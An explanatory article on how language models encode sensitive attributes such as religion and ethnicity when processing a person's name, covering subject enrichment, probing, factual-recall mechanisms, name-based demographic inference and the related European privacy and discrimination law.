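# Sensitive personal attributes that language models encode when they process a person's name

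## What it means for a model to encode an attribute nobody asked about

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They compute each prediction from long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and these numbers can carry information about a person that the text itself does not contain. Suppose a user types "Summarise the career of Samira Valdenholt, who designs bridges," where Valdenholt is an invented person. Once the model has processed her name, the numbers at that point may also carry information about her religion or ethnic origin. The user didn't mention or ask about either, and the finished summary may contain no trace of them.

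### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Models process text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words or fragments of words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which a model may process as a single token, and Emilee, which it may split into "Emi" and "lee". The paper checks nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 models and finds only 4,052 that are a single token in all 12. A name like Samira Valdenholt would almost certainly take several tokens, and the fragments of a rare surname mean little on their own. Researchers pay special attention to the final token of a name because it is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name.

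Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describe two operations in each layer. Attention brings in information from other token positions. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Both add their results to the existing list:

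*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what attention adds and *m*ₗ is what the MLP adds. The hidden state at any layer is the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. If an early layer adds information about religion, that information can remain in the sum, where later layers may or may not use it.

Models of this kind process text from left to right, so attention at a given token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose the prompt is "Samira Valdenholt designs bridges. Summarise her career." The hidden states at her name cannot depend on the request, because the request comes afterwards. The prompt also contains nothing about religion. If those hidden states still carry information about her religion, it must come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, through a process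 that researchers call subject enrichment. An attribute is unqueried if it is present in the hidden state but the prompt neither states it nor asks for it.

### Which attributes count as sensitive

European law has two kinds of list of sensitive personal attributes, and they differ. In data protection law, Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, singles out data that reveal someone's race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

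Anti-discrimination law instead aims to stop people from treating others worse on certain grounds. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* names nine protected characteristics: sex, age, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Article 21 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) goes further with an open-ended list, prohibiting discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, language, political opinion, property, birth, disability or age, among others.

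Discrimination law therefore protects gender and age, but they are not special categories under Article 9. This is easy to miss because names reveal gender more readily than other attributes, and much research measures it. Finding gender in a hidden state is relevant to unequal treatment, but does not show that the model encodes religion or health. Conversely, Article 9 covers political opinion, but the nine British protected characteristics do not include it.

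A sensitive attribute, in the broad sense, is one that either body of law protects or whose disclosure people commonly expect to control. The stakes vary by person and place. Valdenholt may be proud to be known as Muslim in one city but endangered by it in another.

### Readable, used, or in the output

"The model knows she is Muslim" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that someone with the right tools could read her religion from the model's hidden state, that this information affects what the model computes next, or that it appears in the text the model produces.

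Researchers usually show that an attribute is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from a model's hidden states. For religion, they fit the probe on people whose religion they know and test it on others. If it predicts well, the hidden states contain the information. Barez and colleagues count auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of probes, but they warn against concluding more than that the information is present. A hidden state can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it.

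Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little unless we know how well the raw input predicts the same attribute. Garg re-examined published probes that appeared to find a chatbot user's age, gender and education inside a model, and found that the wording of the user's text predicted these about as well. For Valdenholt, the matching baseline would be a classifier that sees only the spelling of her name. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model encodes anything about her in particular.

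Saying that a model causally uses an attribute is a stronger claim than saying that it encodes the attribute. A model uses an encoded attribute if changing the attribute inside the model changes the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to a similar gap in human vision, where scientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

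*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports such a gap in Mistral-7B, which encoded differences between demographic groups that its answers barely reflected. The model had to predict how different American demographic groups had answered Pew opinion surveys. In parts of the model, the arrangement of the groups resembled the real differences between their answers, with a correlation of up to 0.63. But when Robbani replaced the entire demographic identity in the prompt, the predicted answers moved by less than 2% of the model's prediction error. The prompts stated the group outright, so the experiment tested labels such as "Hindu" or "Democrat" rather than names, and it covered only one task. An attribute that hardly affects a survey prediction might still affect the tone of a job reference, so a claim that a model uses an attribute has to specify the output.

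The third claim, that the attribute appears in the output, is the easiest to check and probably the one most people have in mind. But an attribute's absence from the output is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, including questions about who is married to whom. It collected right and wrong answers to each question and measured how often different methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. A classifier trained on hidden states did better than methods that used only the probabilities the model assigns to text. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

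The researchers did ask for the fact in those questions, and they supplied the candidate answers for the classifier to evaluate. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can hold a fact about someone without producing it, but not that a name alone makes the model retrieve the fact. A model might also retrieve Valdenholt's religion only when asked about religion, in which case her religion could appear in the output without having been readable at her name.

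A model can also use an encoded attribute without mentioning it. For example, it could write a slightly less enthusiastic reference for Valdenholt because it encoded her as Muslim. Searching the reference for the word "Muslim" would not reveal this.

### Where a correct attribute comes from

Suppose that Valdenholt is Muslim and that the model gives the right answer when someone asks. It could have reached that answer in several ways.

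The training data may have included a local newspaper profile of Samira that mentioned her mosque. The model's answer would then rest on a memorised association, a link it learned from text about this particular person. Or the answer may rest on a name cue. Samira is a common name in Muslim families, and the model might give the same answer for any Samira. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models saw only the usernames and display names of 263 users of the social network X. They identified gender correctly about 94% of the time and race or ethnicity 69% of the time, but had little success with age.

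A base-rate guess needs even less information. The model gives the most common value in the population, or the value it tends to produce by default, and is right about most people for that reason alone. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name, and tried it with residents of 19 EU countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct sexual orientation in 82.9% of cases, but answering "heterosexual" every time would score about the same in a group where five people in six are heterosexual. When the researchers entered invented names, most of the models they tested still returned confident answers, including "ambidextrous" for handedness.

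Staufer and colleagues point out that guessing the most common value does not explain all of the models' accuracy, which stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes. Names may account for part of this. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy across all traits, against 28.4% for the rest. The chance of guessing a full date of birth is below 1 in 35,000, so when a model gives a public figure's correctly, the date was very likely in its training data. For an attribute with only a few likely values, such as religion, the output alone cannot show whether the model recalled the value, inferred it from the name, or guessed the most common one.

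Each route raises a different privacy question. If Valdenholt's religion comes from the newspaper profile, she can ask whether the company should have trained on it and whether anyone can now remove it. If it comes from her first name, there may be no record of her to delete. The objection is then to profiling, which also affects every other Samira. A base-rate guess discloses nothing about her individually, but it will repeatedly be wrong about people who belong to minorities. In *Position*, a paper on privacy risks beyond memorisation, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) describe the model as a data store in some incidents and an inference engine in others. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and AI and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The other 8% covered topics including the inference of personal attributes.

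All of this assumes that the attribute is correct. If Valdenholt is a Lutheran with an Egyptian grandmother, her first name is a misleading cue, and a reader who trusts the output will treat her as a member of the wrong religion. Staufer and colleagues argue that the harm often comes from attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is accurate. Courts have begun to deal with such cases. In July 2026 a judge refused to end a lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, had brought against Google over false statements generated by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A false attribute that stays in the hidden state does not defame anyone, but it can still cause harm if the model uses it.

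### Who can look inside, and whom the attribute concerns

Most people who want to know what a model associates with a name can only type prompts and read the replies. Researchers who download an open model such as Llama or Qwen have its weights, so they can record hidden states, train probes on them, edit them and observe the effects. The developer of a closed model can do the same with it, but outsiders get only the text and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens. Staufer and colleagues wanted to measure the probability each model assigned to sentences they had chosen, but the commercial chat interfaces gave probabilities only for text the model had generated. They therefore recast the test as a fill-in task, in which the model was given the first two characters of a value and had to complete it.

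A model's outputs are enough to show that an attribute appears in them. If swapping one name for another changes the reply, that is also indirect evidence that the model uses the attribute. Such comparisons need care, because Nayeem and Rafiei show that two names matched in gender, ethnicity and frequency may still differ in how many tokens they take, and that this difference was associated with differences inside the models. Examining how an attribute is represented in the hidden state requires the weights. Valdenholt, checking her own name in a commercial chatbot, can see only the outputs.

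She is also a third party, because someone else typed her name, and she may never learn of it. Mireshghallah and Li call people in her situation bystanders, as distinct from users. A separate line of research studies what models infer about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about the user during an interaction. In one of its examples, a user mentions liking the gym and heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style profile. Such inferences can shape later recommendations. According to *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap" can shift them towards what the model associates with a demographic group.

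A model picks up evidence about a user over a conversation, from topics and phrasing, and the user can object if the advice seems off. A prompt about a third party may supply little more than a name, so whatever the training data contained about that person matters more. The two situations overlap when a chatbot has the user's own name, from a profile, a CV, an email signature or the memory that the service keeps between conversations.

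## How a person's name is turned into a bundle of attributes

Researchers have learned how language models recall facts about a person from their name mainly by studying factual recall, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They call Beats Music the subject, ownership the relation and Apple the attribute. The subject can also be a person, and the relation can be their mother tongue, profession or religion.

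Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the most influential account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They examined two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). For each model they drew about 1,200 fill-in-the-blank prompts from CounterFact, a public collection of factual statements, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results describe what happens when recall succeeds.

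### From the name to the answer

Each layer adds an attention update and an MLP update to the hidden state at every token position. Geva and colleagues wanted to know which updates, at which positions, produce the answer. Only attention carries information between positions, so they blocked the final position from attending to chosen words over consecutive layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

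Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest at earlier layers. The final position thus takes in the relation before the subject. Within the subject, the prediction depended almost entirely on the last token. It usually survived when GPT-2's final position could attend to that token and no other part of the subject, but the probability typically fell by half or more when the final position could attend only to some other part.

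A model completes "Beats Music is owned by" in roughly three steps. In the early layers, the MLPs add information related to Beats Music to the hidden state at "Music", a step called subject enrichment. Information about ownership moves to "by", the final position. In the upper layers, attention at "by" then reads the enriched hidden state at "Music" and extracts "Apple". When the subject is a person, enrichment takes place at the last token of the name.

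Each layer's attention update combines the outputs of several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. To test the extraction step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the word that each layer's attention update promoted most strongly at the final position was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts. The MLP updates matched the answer less often, for 31.3% and 41% of the prompts.

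Some attention heads also store associations in their own weights. One GPT-2 head links "Sven" with "Swedish", "Yuan" with "Chinese", and "oglu", a common ending of Turkish surnames, with "Turkish". Such a head could supply an attribute suggested by the name at the last step of recall, even for a person the model has no facts about.

### What the hidden state at the name contains

A model normally converts its last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer to turn its numbers into words. Geva and colleagues did this at the last subject token and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores.

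They then checked how many of the 50 had anything to do with the subject. For each subject they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and short fragments, which left a set of about 1,100 related tokens. They call the overlap the attributes rate:

attributes rate = |*T* ∩ *A*| / |*T*|

Here *T* is the set of 50 decoded tokens and *A* is the set of related tokens. If 20 of the 50 decoded tokens occur in the Wikipedia set, the rate is 40%.

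At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher at this token than at the other positions Geva and colleagues measured. To test whether a name's tokens already carry these associations before any layer processes them, they also decoded the tokens' embeddings, the numbers the model starts with. Averaged over the subject's tokens, the embeddings gave a rate of 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J. Using only each subject's best-scoring token raised the averages to 19.3% and 28.6%.

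Most of the related words must therefore come from the layers. To find out which part of the layers adds them, the researchers set either the MLP updates or the attention updates at the last subject token to zero for ten layers in a row. Cancelling GPT-2's early MLP updates cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

The decoded words give a more concrete idea of enrichment. These are some of the examples that Geva and colleagues published:

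| Person | Model and layer | Some of the top-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Messier, ice hockey player | GPT-2, layer 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence |
| Mark Messier | GPT-2, layer 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Montreal |
| Joe Montana, American football player | GPT-J, layer 22 | NFL, Football, quarterback, retired |
| Ferruccio Busoni, composer | GPT-J, layer 22 | music, piano, composition, violin |
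| Sukarno, first president of Indonesia | GPT-2, layer 40 | Indonesia, Buddhist, Thailand, Bangkok, Jakarta |

At layer 25, Messier's name yields mostly words associated with names in general, but at layer 35 it yields his sport, his league and two of his teams.

The entry for Sukarno includes "Buddhist", but he was a Muslim. "Thailand" and "Bangkok" don't fit him either, so GPT-2 may have added associations with South-East Asia in general. The attributes rate might not reveal the mistake, because "Buddhist" would count as a related token if one of the Wikipedia paragraphs mentioned a visit by Sukarno to a Buddhist temple. The table also omits the prompts, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the prompt was about religion. It does show that enrichment can add a religion as readily as a sport.

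Language models can associate a name with religion in their early layers. Geva and colleagues examined GPT-2's MLP updates for the name of Bhaktisiddhanta Saraswati, an Indian spiritual leader, and found a strong component at layer 5 that promoted "Hindu", "guru" and "Krishna". He was publicly a religious figure, so this reveals nothing private. But nothing in the experiments suggests that the model handles sensitive associations separately from others.

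A list of 50 words can also miss much of the information in the hidden state. When attention extracted the right answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's hidden state, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A person's religion could therefore be missing from the top 50 and still be available to a later attention head. The conversion into words is also only approximate, especially in early layers. Trained probes can find information that this method misses, but they have their own problems.

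### Does the account hold for newer models?

GPT-2 and GPT-J are small and old by current standards, and neither was further trained to be a chatbot. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) measured the attributes rate in LLaMA-7b and in ten versions of it trained to follow instructions. All ten had a higher rate than the original. Instruction training therefore did not stop the model from adding unrequested attributes to names, and may have increased how many it added. The rate peaked at only about 30%, and Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to different Wikipedia excerpts and prompts. Because the rate depends heavily on such choices, comparisons between models are safest within one study.

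The part of the layer responsible for enrichment varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with up to 14 billion weights, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. They also switched off attention or MLP updates at the last subject token, and measured a variant of the attributes rate that accepts words of similar meaning. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs mattered most, as Geva and colleagues had found. In most models based on Alibaba's Qwen, switching off early attention also caused a marked drop in the rate. One exception was a 3-billion-weight LLaMA model that behaved more like Qwen. In all the models, the important early processing happened at the end of the name.

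In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how early the hidden state at a name is ready for use. They ran 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" through each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the hidden state at the name at a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same numbers, and looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and the model would still answer correctly. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

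They also found that the model typically needed several layers to supply the fact, often with gaps between them. In more than 80% of cases, a different set of layers could also supply it when the researchers forced the model to use that set. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses these backup routes in normal operation, but the routes could mean that changing one place in the model is not enough to delete an attribute.

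The hidden state at an early freezing point might not yet contain the word "German". It might only identify Merkel well enough for an attention head in a later layer to supply the language. Most of these prompts also put the relation before the name, so the results mainly concern attributes specified earlier in the prompt.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) also supports the order of events. Agarwal tested four open models of about 3 to 8 billion weights using activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France and the copied state comes from a prompt about the language of Japan. When Agarwal replaced the final position's hidden state in the middle layers, the models tended to answer "French", which combines the copied relation with the original country. When the replacement was in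 late layers, they tended to answer "Japanese". The final position's hidden state determined the relation used in the answer 10 to 16 layers before it determined the country.

In early and middle layers, the information about the country was at the country's own token. Replacing the hidden state there changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while replacing the one at the final position changed it in about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed. This is strong evidence about when the information moves to the final position, but weaker evidence about enrichment. In the first layers, replacing a token's hidden state is nearly the same as replacing the word, so changing the answer there shows only that the model responds differently to France and Japan. Agarwal's subjects were also things like countries, verbs and chemical elements rather than people.

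A face may trigger the same process as a name in some models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that accept images, found that all the language models it tested used early layers at the subject's tokens and later layers at the end of the prompt. When an image replaced the written subject, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still used both, but LLaVA models, which have an older design, used only the later layers at the end of the prompt.

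These replications make it likely that subject enrichment is a general feature of this type of model, but they do not show that it regularly covers sensitive attributes. The test facts were mostly things like capitals, headquarters and mother tongues, and none of the studies compared a model's hidden states with verified records of people's religion, health or sexual orientation. The models tested were also far smaller than the strongest current ones.

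### Why a later question cannot shape the hidden state at a name

As noted in the previous section, the hidden states at a name cannot depend on a request that comes later. This follows from the way the model computes rather than from experiments.

Suppose the last token of the name is at position *n*. Before the first layer, the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and its position. At every layer, the attention update at position *i* uses only the hidden states at positions 1 to *i*, and the MLP update uses only the one at position *i*. The hidden states up to position *n* therefore contain no information from later tokens at any layer.

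The prompts "Samira Valdenholt designs bridges. Summarise her career." and "Samira Valdenholt designs bridges. What is her religion?" differ only after the name, so the model computes the same hidden states at the name in both. If a researcher finds information about religion in those states, it cannot have come from the question, and it is equally present when the user only wants a summary. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) likewise observes that, in factual recall, enrichment takes place before the model has processed the relation.

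Training may produce this behaviour because a name in the training data can precede a sentence about the person's job, family, beliefs or death, and the name alone does not determine which. If the model attaches many related facts to the name in advance, later positions can use whichever one is relevant.

The argument establishes only that the contents of the hidden state were not a response to the later question. Someone still has to measure whether the hidden state holds a given attribute, because the model might retrieve that attribute only later. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval could also take place at the relation or at the end of the prompt when the relation followed the name.

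#### When the question comes first

In the prompt "What is the religion of Samira Valdenholt?", the word "religion" comes before the name, so the model can attend to it while processing the name and may encode her religion because the question is about religion. The hidden state at her name could then differ from the one after "What is the profession of". Finding her religion with a probe on this prompt therefore wouldn't show that the model encodes it when the question is about something else.

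It is unclear how much the order matters in practice. Geva and colleagues compared prompts that begin with the subject to prompts that don't, and found that information about the subject reached the final position over the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation had a larger effect, across more layers, when the relation came first, but the researchers attribute this at least partly to GPT-like models' heavy dependence on whatever comes first in the prompt. Hochman and colleagues found no strong trend, but few of their prompts put the name first. Neither team tested whether an earlier question changes which attributes appear at the name. A researcher looking for attributes the prompt doesn't ask about can avoid the problem by placing the name first, or can vary the preceding question and check that the attribute remains.

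Real conversations are more complicated than either arrangement. A chatbot usually processes its developer's instructions and all earlier messages before it reaches a name, and a user may repeat the name several times. The model computes a new hidden state for each mention, which can include information from all the text before it.

While a model processes one person's description, it may also encode attributes of someone described earlier. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in a way that implied a trait such as patience or bravery. They trained probes on the hidden states at the full stops. While the model was processing one character's description, the probes could recover that character's trait and, with high accuracy, the previous character's trait. The model encoded the two traits differently, and it didn't appear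 to use its encoding of the previous character's trait when answering direct questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall.

If an employer pastes in a list of applicants and the entry before Valdenholt's mentions an illness, a researcher who carelessly probes the model at her entry might detect the illness and attribute it to her. The prompt states the illness, so it is not strictly an unqueried attribute, but it belongs to another applicant.

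### Heads that extract what nobody asked for

Chughtai and colleagues found that retrieval is less selective than Geva and colleagues' account might suggest. That account could be taken to mean that the final position retrieves only the queried fact, while the other attributes stay at the name. Chughtai and colleagues studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, an open model made for research, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it raised or lowered the score of each possible next word, and how much of that effect came from attending to the subject or to the relation.

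Some attention heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, attended almost entirely to the subject and extracted the same attributes regardless of the attribute requested. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted "basketball", which they describe as misfiring. The head's output did depend on what the model had encoded about the person, since a head that handled sports extracted no sports attributes for Stephen Hawking.

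Other heads attended instead to the words of the relation and promoted many countries at once, regardless of the subject. Some heads did both, and the MLPs at the final position also promoted many answers of the right type. The model adds up all these contributions to reach its answer. For Michael Jordan, "basketball" gets support because it fits him and "Spain" because it is a country, but the United States gets support for both reasons and scores highest. This explains why wrong but related words often ranked high among the model's candidate answers.

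For privacy, this means that information about an attribute nobody asked about can pass from the name to the position where the model chooses its next word, and raise a word's score there. Another word usually scores higher, so a reader would see no sign of the attribute. Experiments on outputs are needed to determine whether these small increases ever change the text in a way that matters to the person.

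The evidence is limited because Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small set of prompts by hand, looked only briefly at other models, and studied relations such as sports, countries and capital cities. They did not look for a head that extracts religion or sexual orientation. But their prompts always put the subject first, so the hidden states that the misfiring heads read could not have depended on the question.

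### Whose name brings up facts

A model can retrieve facts about a person only if it learned them in training. A famous footballer's name appears in the training data thousands of times, but a bridge engineer's may appear twice or not at all. Even when the model has learned facts about a person, it has to connect them with the right person among those who share the name.

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models distinguish the entities that names refer to. They collected the hidden states for many mentions of people, places and organisations, and checked whether mentions of the same entity lay close together and apart from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one entity went by several names. Most of the separation came from context.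 In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, where the model had separated mentions of Georgia the country from those of the American state.

Sakata and colleagues entered the sentence twice and took their measurements at the second mention of the name, so that the model could use the whole sentence. A name at the start of a prompt lacks that context. Because the model reads from left to right, two people called Michael Jordan must receive exactly the same hidden state if the text up to that point is identical. A less famous Michael Jordan therefore starts out with whatever the model associates with the basketball player, and only later words can correct it.

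How often a name appears in the training data also affects how well the full name can be recovered from the hidden state at its last token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) trained a prompt to make the model write out the name from that hidden state alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models seem to treat names as units. Success depended more on how often the name occurred in a large training corpus than on how many tokens it had.

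The remaining third of the names show that the last token of a name does not always hold the whole name. Using a different method, Hochman and colleagues could decode the full name along only about one in ten of the routes their models used to compute an attribute. A hidden state can apparently lead to the right fact about a person without containing a recoverable copy of their name.

The effect of frequency depends on the size of the model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how accurately models recall scholarly references, and found that accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how common a topic was in the training data. These two factors accounted for about 60% of the variation among 16 models. Larger models improved mainly on rarer topics rather than equally on all of them. The study did not test facts about people, but if they follow the same pattern,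 larger models will recall more about people who are mentioned only occasionally.

A probe can estimate from a name alone how accurately a language model will answer questions about that person. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces one called KEEN. Gottesman and Geva gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the hidden state at the end of the name from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. KEEN multiplies each number in these hidden states by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it to predict the share of questions about a subject that the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects, including people, organisations and films, with about five questions on each.

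On subjects outside its training set, KEEN's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy in answering questions at 0.58 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Another version predicted the factual accuracy of biographies the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page predicted question-answering accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. But a rescaled count of page visits did nearly as well as KEEN in one of the biography tests, so KEEN may partly measure fame.

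Gottesman and Geva then trained copies of LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia passages, each copy on a different one of 20 subjects. On average, the share of correct answers about that subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. Answers about other subjects got worse, but their KEEN scores barely changed. For 85 subjects whose accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, the researchers passed hidden states from the middle of the retrained model directly to its second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later processing. This brought accuracy almost back to its earlier level, which showed that the information was still encoded at the name but no longer reached the model's answers.

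KEEN estimates how much information a model has about a person, but doesn't identify which facts it has. The questions behind the scores included some about sensitive attributes, such as George Washington's religion, which Pythia 12B correctly gave as Episcopalian. But two people could have the same score even if the model can give one person's religion and only the other's birthplace. A low score for Valdenholt would suggest that the model has few facts about her in particular, but the model could still guess based on her first name.

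## What models guess from the name alone

A model that has learned nothing about a person can still guess their gender, ethnicity, age and origin from their name, because first names and surnames are more common in some groups than in others.

Published tables show how much information a name carries. *Science under Threat?*, a 2026 paper on economics research, used a US Census Bureau file of about 162,000 surnames that gives the percentage of each surname's bearers in six racial and ethnic groups. For first names, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a dataset of more than 136,000 names from American voter records, many of which occur in several groups. Nationalize.io, a commercial service that *The Legibility Gap* (2026) used, lists the likely countries for a surname in ranked order, with a probability for each. First names also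 hint at age because fashions change, so an American called Mildred is probably older than one called Madison.

Language models learn similar associations without such tables. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, attributes this to training text in which full names appear near words for ethnic, religious and national groups. A wedding notice may name both the couple and their temple, and a match report may list the players of a Korean team. Models are trained to predict the next word, and associating the surname Kim with Korea helps them do so.

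Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found such an association inside Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to recognise which ethnic group a sentence was about, then looked for neurons, the individual units of an MLP, whose output resembled the probe's learned pattern for each group. One neuron that matched "Asian" had Li, yuan, Dong, Huang and Wang among its top decoded tokens. This links the surnames to the category but does not show that the neuron responds when the model processes "Huang", because the probe was trained on toxic statements about ethnic groups rather than on people's names.

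### Guesses about strangers

Dasanaike tested the guesses on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. The samples contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly guessed the race of 82.8% of the Florida voters from their full names alone, and 69.7% from their surnames alone. Adding the county to the full name raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

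Memorised voter records can't explain Gemini's accuracy, so the model must be generalising from names. To test for memorisation, Dasanaike shuffled first names and surnames within each racial group to create combinations that appeared in none of the voter files. Gemini classified 84.5% of these correctly in North Carolina, compared with 82.0% of the real names. It also did about as well on people who had first registered in 2025, after its training data ended, as on people who had registered by 2010 (81.8% and 84.5%, a difference within sampling error). For surnames too rare to appear in the Census file, its accuracy was 86.5%.

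However, the prompts included a request for the person's race. The experiment therefore shows what a model can infer when asked, but not whether the hidden state at the name contains the same guess without that request.

### How a name changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone belongs to a group, given their name. Write *G* for membership of the group and *N* for having the name:

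P(*G* | *N*) = P(*G*) P(*N* | *G*) / [P(*G*) P(*N* | *G*) + P(not *G*) P(*N* | not *G*)]

P(*G*) is the prior, the group's share of the population before anyone considers the name. P(*N* | *G*) is how common the name is inside the group, and P(*N* | not *G*) is how common it is outside it. The result, P(*G* | *N*), is the posterior.

Suppose that 5% of women in a country are Muslim, and that one in 500 Muslim women and one in 50,000 other women are called Samira. Among a million women, 100 of the 50,000 Muslims and 19 of the 950,000 others would have the name. Knowing that a woman is called Samira therefore raises the probability that she is Muslim from 5% to 100/119, or 84%, but 19 of the 119 Samiras are not Muslim.

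The same name can mean something different elsewhere. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical:

| Country | Muslim women per million women | Muslim women called Samira | Other women called Samira | Probability that a Samira is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 100 | 19 | 84% |
| B | 5,000 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| C | 5,000 | 10 | 199 | 5% |

Country B has the same naming habits as country A but a tenth as many Muslims. In country C, the name Samira has also become fashionable among non-Muslim women, so it is now a weak sign of religion. A model that has learned the associations of country A will be wrong about the religion of most Samiras in country C.

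American researchers often do this calculation explicitly. Their standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines Census figures for a surname with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. A language model does not have to do this calculation, and its guesses can differ from what the name supports. When Dasanaike compared probabilities with outcomes in Florida, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for BISG. GPT-5.4 mini, set to reason at length, labelled 91% of a racially balanced sample White and classified only 33% of the sample correctly. With reasoning switched off, it classified 73% correctly. When reasoning at length, the model apparently set the name aside and made something close to a base-rate guess.

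### Names across countries

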